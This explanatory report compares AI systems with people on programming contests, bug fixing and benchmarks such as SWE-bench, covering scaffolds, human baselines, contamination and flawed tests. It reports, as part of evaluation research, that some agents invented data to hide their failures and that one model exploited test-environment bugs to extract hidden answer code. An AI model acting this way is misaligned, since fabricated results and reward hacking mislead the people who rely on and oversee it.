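# Where AI Systems Already Outperform People at Cognitive Work: Debugging, Coding and the Spread to Other Tasks

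## How AI systems and people are compared on a task

AI systems such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude now do a good deal of work that used to need a trained person, including writing software, finding bugs, solving mathematical problems and drafting reports. They beat skilled professionals on some of these tasks but fail at others that a beginner could do. Researchers and companies publish many comparisons between AI systems and people. These often seem to contradict each other, usually because "outperform" can mean several different things.

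### Tasks and jobs

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable end, such as fixing a bug or checking an attendance sheet. A job is a set of tasks, plus the responsibility for choosing among them, dealing with colleagues and remembering past problems. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database divides occupations into tasks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) counts 923 occupations and 18,796 task requirements in the database, and narrows these to 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations that people do at a computer.

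An AI system can beat people on many of the tasks in a job and still be unable to do the job. One well-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can do every job with an eight-hour day. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and an experienced worker has knowledge of the project that someone taking a test lacks.

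Coverage is the share of a stated list of tasks on which an AI system meets a stated human standard. It does not measure how much people use AI on those tasks. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) sorts tasks by whether a 2026 chatbot agent can cut the working time by at least half at equal quality. One label is for tasks where the agent can do this with ordinary browser and workspace access. Another is for tasks where somebody would first have to build extra software around the agent. That software may not exist yet, and including these tasks can change a coverage figure a lot.

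### Models, agents and scaffolds

An AI model is a trained network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. On its own it can answer a question about a bug but cannot open the file that contains it. An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools such as a code editor or a command line, until it finishes or stops without finishing. The software that connects the model to these tools is the scaffold, often called a harness. It passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the results and determines how much of the earlier work remains in the model's input at each step.

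The scaffold used to run a model can have a large effect on its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports results on a benchmark of small games that players must work out without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9%, at a lower reasoning setting, with a scaffold that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next.

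The title of Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) slightly overstates the harness's role. No leading model had reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, so Astra's 62.7% with the plainer scaffold was already a big jump.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the model and its scaffold as a whole system, provided that the people in the comparison get the same tools. They recommend this because people use the whole system and because developers often do not disclose how its parts fit together. They acknowledge that crediting the scaffold's work to the model is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

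### Four choices behind "outperform"

Any claim that an AI system outperforms people depends on which people it was compared with, under what conditions, on what measure, and at what level of reliability, even if the writer doesn't state these choices.

An AI system may be compared with average workers, experts, the best people in the world or a team. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, and reporting what percentage of them the system outscores. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. A system could outscore 99% of the first group on a programming task and still do worse than most of METR's contractors. The comparison group can also differ within a single benchmark. An ARC-AGI-3 score compares the system with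 the second-best of ten first-time players on each game, as The Decoder explained, but ARC Prize used the median person it tested when it said that Astra took fewer actions than people.

The conditions of a comparison include the time limit, the tools and how much the person already knows about the project. METR's contractors start each task with no prior knowledge of the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who had worked on that code for years might need much less time.

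A hiring test at Anthropic shows how much the time limit alone can change the result of a comparison. Applicants have to speed up a program for a simulated chip, and more than 1,000 have taken the test. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, by Tristan Hume, the engineer who designed the test, reports that Claude Opus 4 beat almost all of them within the original four-hour limit. Hume then made the problem harder and cut the limit to two hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score within that time. The person who set that score had made heavy use of Claude 4, so the baseline was already a person working with AI. But with unlimited time, the fastest human solution was still well ahead of anything Claude had produced when Hume wrote in January 2026.

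Comparisons can measure success rate, quality, speed or cost, and the results often differ by measure. Wang and colleagues gave 16 realistic office and engineering tasks to 48 human workers and four agent set-ups. The agents were 88.3% faster and 90.4% to 96.2% cheaper, but their work was worse, and some of them invented data to hide what they could not do. Newer agents probably do better than these 2025 ones, but results can still differ by measure.

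Scoring rules can also make a score easy to misread. ARC-AGI-3 divides the human's number of actions by the AI system's and squares the result, with a cap at 100%. An agent that solves a level in 20 actions when the person needed 10 therefore scores 25% on that level. So Astra's 62.7% is not the share of games it finished.

Reliability is what comparisons of AI systems and people most often leave out. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates an agent's average success rate from the share of tasks it solves on every one of several repeated runs, and the gap can be wide. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of customer-service requests and one of general assistant work. From the early 2024 models to the mid-2026 ones, accuracy improved greatly but overall reliability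 improved only a little. This evidence is limited to two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and the reliability gains on customer service were moderate. Still, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may work well as an assistant but badly when unattended.

### A hundred bugs

An invented example combines the four choices. A company gives the same list of 100 software bugs to a large group of engineers, each working alone for a 40-hour week. The median engineer fixes 60 and the best engineer fixes 85. An AI agent with the same instructions and tools fixes 70 in two hours. Tests that neither the engineers nor the agent can see determine whether a bug is fixed.

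| Claim | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fixes more of these bugs than the median engineer | True | 70 against 60 |
| The agent fixes more of them than any engineer | False | The best engineer fixes 85 |
| The agent works faster than the best engineer | True | 35 fixes an hour against about 2 |
| The agent can fix whatever the median engineer can | Unknown | Up to 30 of the engineer's 60 could be among the agent's failures |
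| The agent beats two median engineers working together | Unknown | Their combined total could be anywhere from 60 to 100, depending on overlap |
| The agent is a better engineer | Does not follow | Fixing bugs from a list is one task within the job |

A different measure can reverse the result. Suppose a senior colleague reviews every patch that passed the tests and rejects 15 of the agent's and 3 of the median engineer's because they break something the tests don't cover. The agent then trails the engineer, 55 patches to 57.

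Review time also reduces the agent's speed advantage, because ordinary work has no hidden tests to separate good patches from bad. Suppose the agent submits patches for all 100 bugs without marking the 30 bad ones, and each patch takes 15 minutes to review. Review then takes 25 hours, and the whole job takes 27. The median engineer submits 60 patches, which take 15 hours to review, for a total of 55 hours. With review included, the agent is about twice as fast as the engineer, compared with 20 times as fast on the raw times of two hours and 40.

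An average of 70 out of 100 bugs can come from a steady agent that fixes the same 70 every time, or from an erratic agent that has an independent 70% chance of fixing each bug on each attempt. Over five runs, the steady agent fixes its 70 bugs every time, but the erratic agent succeeds on all five runs for only about 17 bugs (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), which makes it a poor choice to run unattended overnight. However, if the company has a quick test that recognises a correct patch, it can run the erratic agent five times and keep whatever passes. On average, at least one of the five attempts succeeds for more than 99 of the 100 bugs (1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.998). That is more than the best engineer fixes, but the method only works on tasks where answers are easy to check.

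Real agents seem to fall between the two. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Comparing a system with people also requires a human baseline, the measured performance of particular people on the same tasks. A system that scores 70% is far behind professionals if they average 95%, and far ahead of them if they average 30%.

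Two sets of guidelines explicitly call for a human baseline. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for grading benchmarks, gives full points only to those that state human performance and explain how they obtained it. It also includes a question about whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for developers' tests of chemical and biological abilities, calls for the human figures and any differences between the test given to people and the one given to the AI system. Where no baseline exists, it calls for an explanation and another point of comparison, such as earlier models' scores.

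Even with a baseline, a score can mislead. For example, a benchmark can become saturated, meaning the best systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. METR had a similar problem in 2026, when it began to warn that its task suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

Scores can also stall well below 100% if some tasks are broken. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real bug reports, the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score only around 84%.

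Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce, for at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks, either the original human fix or word-for-word details of the problem statement. Contamination raises scores and flawed tests lower them, and when a benchmark has both problems, it is hard to tell which has the larger effect. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test sets, which reduce contamination but don't fix flawed tests.

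Reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task, can make a measurement unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment, and on one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours when those attempts were marked as failures and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR regards neither figure as a robust measurement.

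### Jagged abilities

People who use AI systems soon notice that a system can do well on one task and badly on a similar one. Researchers call such abilities "jagged", a term that *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that answers one prompt clearly and correctly, then gives a confident, wrong answer to another that looks much the same. The paper cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

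In tests with Duke University that The Decoder described in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 used a scaffold that people had built by hand. It scored 97.1% on an ARC-AGI-3 game those people already knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

Human skill is uneven too, but in familiar ways. An employer can assume that an engineer who tracks down a subtle timing fault can also rename a variable without breaking the program. An AI system that succeeds at a hard task may still fail at an easy-looking one, and failure at an easy-looking task is weak evidence that it will fail at a hard one. Comparisons with people therefore have to be made task by task, and an average over many tasks can hide both where the system is far ahead and where it is useless.

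### The kinds of evidence

The available evidence differs mainly in how firmly the four choices are fixed. Contests come first because nearly everything is set in advance, including the problems, the time limit and the human entrants. Benchmarks come next and cover many more tasks, but often with little or no human data for comparison. Trials are third, and in these researchers compare people working with and without AI help. Workplace records, from companies whose staff already hand work to agents, are closer to real jobs but harder to interpret, since the tools, the staff and the choice of work all change at once. Forecasts come last because they extend the other measurements into the future, along with any errors in them.

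## Short programming problems and contests

Programming contests provide human results to compare AI systems with, and a program marks the answers. The organisers write new problems for each event, so the training data of a system that competes live almost certainly does not include them.

### How a contest problem works

A problem statement is about a page long. It describes the task, specifies the format of the input and output, and gives one or more small examples with their answers. The contestant writes a program and submits it to a server, which runs it on hidden tests. To pass, the program must give the right answers within limits on time and memory.

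Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, give a medium-difficulty problem called "Backspace" as their example. Someone types a string of letters, s, but can press backspace in place of any letter, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must decide whether the result can be a second string, t. From "ababa" the typist can get "ba" but not "bb". The strings can be 100,000 letters long and the program has two seconds, so trying every combination of key presses would take too long. Instead, the program can compare the strings in a single pass, starting from the end. If the last letters match, it moves on to the letters before them. If they don't, the typist must have pressed backspace at that point, which also deletes the letter before, so the program skips two letters of s. The code is short, and most of the difficulty is in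 thinking of this method.

Contests score answers differently, and *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of two big ones. One is the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school pupils, which has six problems over two five-hour days. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, and a program that handles only some of the cases earns partial credit. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and roughly the top twelfth of contestants win gold.

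At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours, and a problem counts only if the program passes every test. Teams that solve the same number of problems are ranked by penalty time, which is the sum of the minutes from the start of the contest to each accepted answer, plus 20 minutes for every earlier wrong submission on a problem the team went on to solve. On the ICPC (2025) scoreboard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed eighth with nine problems solved and 1,123 penalty minutes, of which 943 came from its solution times and 180 from nine wrong submissions.

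The Japanese contest site AtCoder holds a World Tour Finals with 12 human finalists in each of two divisions. In the algorithm division, finalists solve problems with exact answers, like Backspace but far harder. In the heuristic division, they spend hours on an open-ended optimisation task, and the best-scoring program wins.

### Generating, testing and submitting

AlphaCode, a system from Google's DeepMind laboratory, was the first to reach the level of an ordinary contestant. Its model wrote a huge number of candidate programs for each problem, sometimes millions. The system ran them on the examples in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, about 99%. Tens of thousands could remain, so a second model generated more test inputs, and the system grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. Wrong programs fail in many different ways while correct ones give the same outputs,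 so the largest groups were the most likely to be correct. The system submitted one program from each of these groups, up to ten in all.

Li and colleagues simulated entering AlphaCode in ten contests on the site Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants. Its estimated rank was in the top 54.3% on average and ranged from the top 20.9% to the top 73.9%.

Newer systems also use the judge's verdicts to improve their answers. Ficek and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA use a procedure called GenCorrect. Their model writes up to 200 programs, and software submits ten that differ from one another. The judge scores each part of the problem, and the model uses those scores and some of the earlier programs to write another batch. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions that the IOI allows.

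The extra attempts helped much more on the IOI problems than on the ICPC problems. On the 2025 IOI problems, the larger of the team's two general-purpose contest models scored 304 points out of 600 with one program per problem and 502 after five rounds, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the judge reports only pass or fail, the same model improved only from 9.0 problems solved to 9.6. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass or fail result gives the model too little information to improve its programs.

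### The 2025 finals

An OpenAI system narrowly missed a bronze medal at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). A year later its successor placed sixth against 330 people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). It competed in an online track with the same five-hour sessions and cap of 50 submissions as the human contestants. OpenAI used several general-purpose models together and did not train any of them specially for the contest.

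At the ICPC World Finals that September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems. *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals* (2025) reported that the best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, enough for second place. *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* (Ticong, 2025) noted that one of the ten was a problem no human team solved. GPT-5 solved 11 of OpenAI's 12, and an unreleased experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission.

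The AI systems competed at the ICPC under conditions close to those of the human teams but not identical. OpenAI's system had the same problem set, the same five hours and an official judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Willison (2025) learned from an OpenAI researcher that it could run code but had no internet access. Google's system ran remotely and started ten minutes after the students. Under a post by jonathanirvings on Codeforces, one sceptical commenter quoted the announcements as saying that OpenAI was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". Neither company's system had to work within the human teams' limit of one computer for three people.

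A person still won one major final in 2025, when the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat an OpenAI model by about 9.5% in AtCoder's ten-hour heuristic contest. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives the scores as roughly 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion. The model had led for much of the contest and finished ahead of the other 11 human finalists. Dębiak is a former OpenAI employee, and the company had adapted the model for the contest, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025).

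### The 2026 finals

That human lead lasted only months. An agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI placed first in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour event, ahead of 804 people. It found a method the problem's setters had not anticipated. Aliyeva (2026) reported in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* that the agent ran on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and cost about $1,300.

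OpenAI then won both divisions of the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, an event it sponsored. The organisers had picked a heuristic problem meant to favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to estimate.

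In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the human runner-up. Two hours in, no human finalist had solved more than one problem, and the system was stuck on problems D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E later. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small scaffold for scaling up its computing and no internet access. Borys Minaiev, who works on such models at OpenAI, said the company's system from six months earlier could not have solved most of these problems.

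The system and the human finalists found different problems hard. The system solved problem C early, but no human finalist solved it in seven hours. The system was stuck on problem D for about three hours, though at least one person solved it.

The IOI in August had 386 contestants from 97 countries (Raxmatullayeva, *From code to reasoning*, 2026). Xu Qiwen of China came first with 498.27 points out of 600 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 on the same problems during the contest, before they became public. The entry was unofficial, so it isn't in the IOI's rankings. Ficek and colleagues believe the system is the first AI to outscore the top contestant on any IOI problem set.

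They also ran their standard procedure five more times after the contest. The scores averaged 521.7 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest would have left Xu in first place by about three points.

The ICPC has no 2026 result yet. The Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates of the World Finals as 15–20 November 2026, but the ICPC now lists them for 4–9 April 2027. Students therefore last beat the leading AI systems at a World Finals in 2024 or earlier.

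### Attempts and computing power

NVIDIA's system kept to the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem, but it wrote far more programs than it submitted. In the live run it wrote 200 programs in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the last, about 1,800 per problem. On the previous year's problems, the model averaged around 84,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models write) per program. At that rate, the live run would have used about 150 million tokens per problem. At its peak the run used 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. Ficek and colleagues state that the system and the human contestants did not have equal resources.

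A human team can't try 200 approaches to one problem without giving up on the others. On the 2025 ICPC scoreboard, the teams in seventh to thirteenth place each solved nine problems and made between 11 and 20 submissions in the whole contest.

This matters a lot to anyone asking whether the model reasons better than Xu Qiwen, since a single attempt by the model might well lose, but less to someone who wants a correct program by the end of the afternoon and can pay for the chips. The price of a given result is also falling. A much smaller NVIDIA model, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, averaged 468 points on the 2025 IOI problems with GenCorrect, also above the gold threshold.

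### A timed test for job applicants

Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers is closer to paid work than a contest. The score is the number of clock cycles that the applicant's program takes on the simulated chip, so lower is better. Hume published these results in January 2026, on a version of the problem close to the one applicants had been taking:

| Who or what | Time | Clock cycles |
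|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, automated scaffold | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Best applicant, with help from Claude 4 | 2 hours | About 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session | 2 hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, automated scaffold | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, automated scaffold | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved scaffold | Many hours | 1,363 |
| Fastest human solution | Unlimited | Well below Claude's best; no figure given |

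In the ordinary session, Opus 4.5 passed Anthropic's hiring threshold in under an hour and then stopped because it wrongly concluded, as most applicants do, that memory speed made further progress impossible. Hume then told the model what cycle count was achievable, and it found the trick. The model therefore had a useful hint when it tied the best applicant at 1,790 cycles, though the automated run did even better in the same two hours.

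Hume's figures end with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the human lead with unlimited time may be gone.

Hume had solved a hard problem at work that involved rearranging data on a chip, and based the first replacement test on it. Opus 4.5 solved it when allowed to reason for longer. Hume suspected that the model had plenty of training data on the problem, because engineers on many platforms have struggled with it. The second replacement was a set of puzzles that use a tiny, unusual instruction set, of a kind few people have written about. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried, and people could still beat it on the rest.

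### What a contest win shows

Winning these finals is strong evidence that a system can invent an algorithm for a new, hard, precisely stated problem and write a correct program for it within hours. No AI system could do this a few years ago, and it is a real part of programming.

The result generalizes best to familiar types of problem. Each contest uses new problems, but they belong to an old and very well-documented genre. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 past problems for training, and teaching their small model from worked solutions to such problems raised its single-attempt score on the 2025 IOI from 130 points to 280. Few companies have that many solved examples of their own kind of problem, and results on Hume's odd puzzles suggest that models can do worse on unfamiliar ones.

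A contest problem also comes with a lot of help that ordinary work lacks. The statement is complete, and contestants can be sure that a solution exists because the organisers have one. Hume's hint gave Claude much the same assurance, which helped a lot. A programmer at a company often has to find out what the customer wants, decide whether it is feasible, and choose when to stop improving the program.

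Contests include some debugging, but the faults are easy to find because they are in a program of perhaps a hundred lines that the contestant has just written. In a company, a fault may be anywhere in code that other people wrote years ago. Benchmarks built from reported bugs in real projects test debugging in this second setting. Messy code also does no harm in a contest, because nobody has to maintain the program.

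Hume says the work left for performance engineers at Anthropic is hard debugging, systems design, performance analysis, working out how to verify that systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. Hume adds that these skills are difficult to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. A five-hour contest with an automatic judge is unlikely to measure them.

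## Fixing reported bugs in existing code

Much of a programmer's work is on code that already exists, and fixing a bug there usually starts with a report. On GitHub, the website where many open-source projects keep their code, a user opens an "issue" that describes what went wrong. A programmer responds with a proposed change to the code, called a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews the pull request and decides whether to accept, or "merge", it.

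Getting from the issue to the pull request takes four steps: reproduce the fault, find the code that causes it, change that code, and check that the change works and breaks nothing else. One example is a bug in pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. Users can tell pylint to ignore certain files, but someone reported that it checked those files anyway in recursive mode, which checks a folder and every folder inside it. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) traced how three agents, OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus, handled this report. They ran on models from 2024 and 2025. Agents running on current models would probably do better, but they go through the same steps.

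### Reproducing the fault

An agent first writes a short script or test that triggers the fault. The test should fail now and pass once the bug is fixed, so the agent can rerun it at the end. For the pylint bug, that means making a folder with a file that pylint should ignore, running pylint in recursive mode and checking whether it reports problems in that file. SWE-agent triggered the fault, but Prometheus hit a recursion limit before doing so.

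Often the hard part of reproducing a bug is getting the project to run at all, because a large project needs particular versions of a lot of other software. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) lists this among the main obstacles. A system called Otter reproduced only 29% of the issues in one benchmark, according to *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025).

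Newer models still often fail to fix reported bugs. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,077 recent GitHub issues in languages other than Python, plus a small set of Windows issues. The best of the six models tested, GPT-5.5, fixed 35.8% on average. Agents that failed to reproduce a bug or check their fix had mostly not worked out how to run the project. This breakdown is rough, because an AI model sorted the failures into categories and its proportions differed from human labels by up to 20%.

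### Finding the cause

All three agents worked out what was wrong with pylint. It applied the ignore settings too late, after the function `_discover_files` had gone through the folders and collected every Python file. Prometheus found the cause just by reading the code.

Human programmers spend more than half of their debugging time finding the faulty code, according to research cited in *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026). AI agents do this quickly by searching the code for names in the bug report, opening the files that come up and following calls between functions. Shi and colleagues ran three small, cheap models on 500 Python bugs and 854 Java bugs. With no help, the agents opened a file that the human fix had changed for 88.6% to 99.4% of the bugs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Six specialised tools for locating faults did not help. Success rates fell in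 17 of 18 comparisons, though never by more than 4.45 percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

They then gave one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, hints taken from the human fix for each bug. The table shows the share of bugs it fixed on SWE-bench Verified, on the same bugs after an AI agent had removed clues about their location from the reports, and on 221 larger bugs from a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

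| Hint given with the report | Verified | Verified, clues removed | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 68.4% | 50.2% |
| The right files | 74.2% | 72.4% | 52.0% |
| The right functions or classes | 76.2% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| The cause of the fault | 77.8% | 75.4% | 52.9% |
| The right functions or classes, and the cause | 80.0% | 81.4% | 52.9% |

On Verified, telling the agent why the program failed helped more than telling it exactly where the fault was, which suggests that understanding a fault is harder for the agent than finding it. The evidence is somewhat weak because each bug got only one run per condition, and the explanations were based on the human fixes, so they may have given away part of the answer. On the larger Pro bugs, no hint helped much.

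In *RepoLaunch*, by contrast, not finding the right code was a major reason agents failed. Part of the difference comes from the counting, since Li, Li and colleagues looked only at failed runs and counted the code as found only if the agent had viewed every file that the human fix changed. Bug reports also differ in how much they reveal about where the bug is. Knowing the right files raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 4.0 points when the clues were removed, compared with 0.8 points before. Agents find the code easily when the report more or less names it, but without that help they still fail on some bugs because they don't find the right code.

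### Changing the code and checking the change

The obvious fix for pylint was to apply the ignore settings inside `_discover_files`, but that function was a static method, which in Python has no access to the settings of the running program. OpenHands fixed the bug by converting the function into one that can read the settings. SWE-agent left the function static. Its first change made pylint ignore every file, and it then spent its time debugging and adding test cases without ever accessing the settings. Prometheus planned the right change but kept reading about how the settings worked until it hit another limit, and never wrote a patch.

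To check a change, an agent reruns the script it wrote in the first step and then runs the project's own tests, which can catch damage the script misses. SWE-agent's first attempt stopped pylint from checking anything, and a script that only looked at the ignored file would still have passed. In *RepoLaunch*, breaking features that used to work accounted for 5.9% of the failures on Linux. Agents getting stuck in a loop of failing edits accounted for 23.4% of failures in GPT-4's time, but less than 4% in these newer runs.

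OpenHands's patch worked, but it searched folders it could have skipped. The human fix also moved some duplicated logic into one shared function. Tests of pylint's behaviour would not detect either difference, though a maintainer might care about both.

### How an issue becomes a test

SWE-bench, a benchmark that a group at Princeton released in 2023, tests this kind of work. The researchers took issues that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, they restored the code to its state just before the fix and kept the tests that came with the fix. Some of these tests fail until the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and catch changes that break something else. The agent gets the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests, and it solves the task only if every test passes.

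One of the tasks comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break, because a symbol in its pattern for valid names allows one there. The human fix replaced that symbol with a stricter one in two places. A suitable test submits such a name and passes only if Django rejects it.

Many of the original tasks were unfair, for instance because the issue left out something the tests required. OpenAI therefore had experienced engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers reviewing each task. In August 2024 it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

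### From 2% to 97%

The best system in October 2023 resolved 1.96% of the issues, according to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026). The paper plots this as a score on Verified, which did not exist yet. The figure is for the original 2,294 issues, including the unfair ones, so improvement since then looks slightly faster than it was. Part of the early progress came from better tools. SWE-agent reached 12.5% with the same underlying model after its developers gave it commands designed for finding, editing and testing code.

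By February 2026 the top score on Verified was 80.9%, and OpenAI had stopped reporting its results and urged other developers to do the same. It cited the flawed tests and the contamination described earlier. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks it audited, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. For example, the tests for one pylint task fail any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things the issue left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests check the fixes for three.

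Contamination can help a model pass such tests. Another Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on that task included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Gemini 3 Flash produced the new pattern and the exact line numbers of the fix when given only the ID number of the username task.

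Scores kept rising after OpenAI dropped the benchmark. As of 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.00% on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, at an average of $1.29 and just under ten minutes per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.40% for about ten cents a task. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated.

That 97% is hard to reconcile with the ceiling of around 84% that OpenAI's audit implied. Opus 5 solved 485 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 or so that the audit found seriously flawed. The score alone doesn't show whether the model remembered the answers, whether it has become good at guessing what a project's tests require, or whether OpenAI's reviewers were too harsh.

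Results on newer issues suggest that Verified scores overstate models' ability, though they don't show by how much. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on Verified in Vals AI's runs but averaged 35.8% on the *RepoLaunch* issues. Those issues are in other programming languages, and some need Windows. A mostly automatic process selected them, so some may be unfair too.

### SWE-bench Pro and its repairs

The data company Scale AI designed a harder successor, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these, 731 are public, 858 are held back, and 276 come from the private code of start-ups. The public tasks use code under "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Scale AI expected AI developers to leave such code out of their training data. People rewrote each issue as a clear problem statement with a list of requirements.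 The fixes are also much larger, averaging 107 lines across four files.

When SWE-bench Pro launched in September 2025, GPT-5 scored 23.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 23.1%, while most top models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. On Pro's private code, GPT-5 scored 14.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8%. OpenAI recommended Pro as the replacement for Verified, and within eight months of Pro's launch the best public score had risen to 80.3%.

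OpenAI then audited Pro and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents with access to the code investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

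As in Verified, some tests were too strict and some instructions left out requirements. Other tests were so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. Engineers chose thin tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI attributes much of this to where the tasks come from. Maintainers write tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with the contributor, not to judge every possible solution.

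The benchmark's owner has since repaired it. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) fixed 391 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642. Two-thirds of the tasks therefore needed some work, but that doesn't mean two-thirds were broken in OpenAI's sense. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, for example to run just the relevant tests instead of the whole project's. Whenever the team rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix had to solve the task from the new text.

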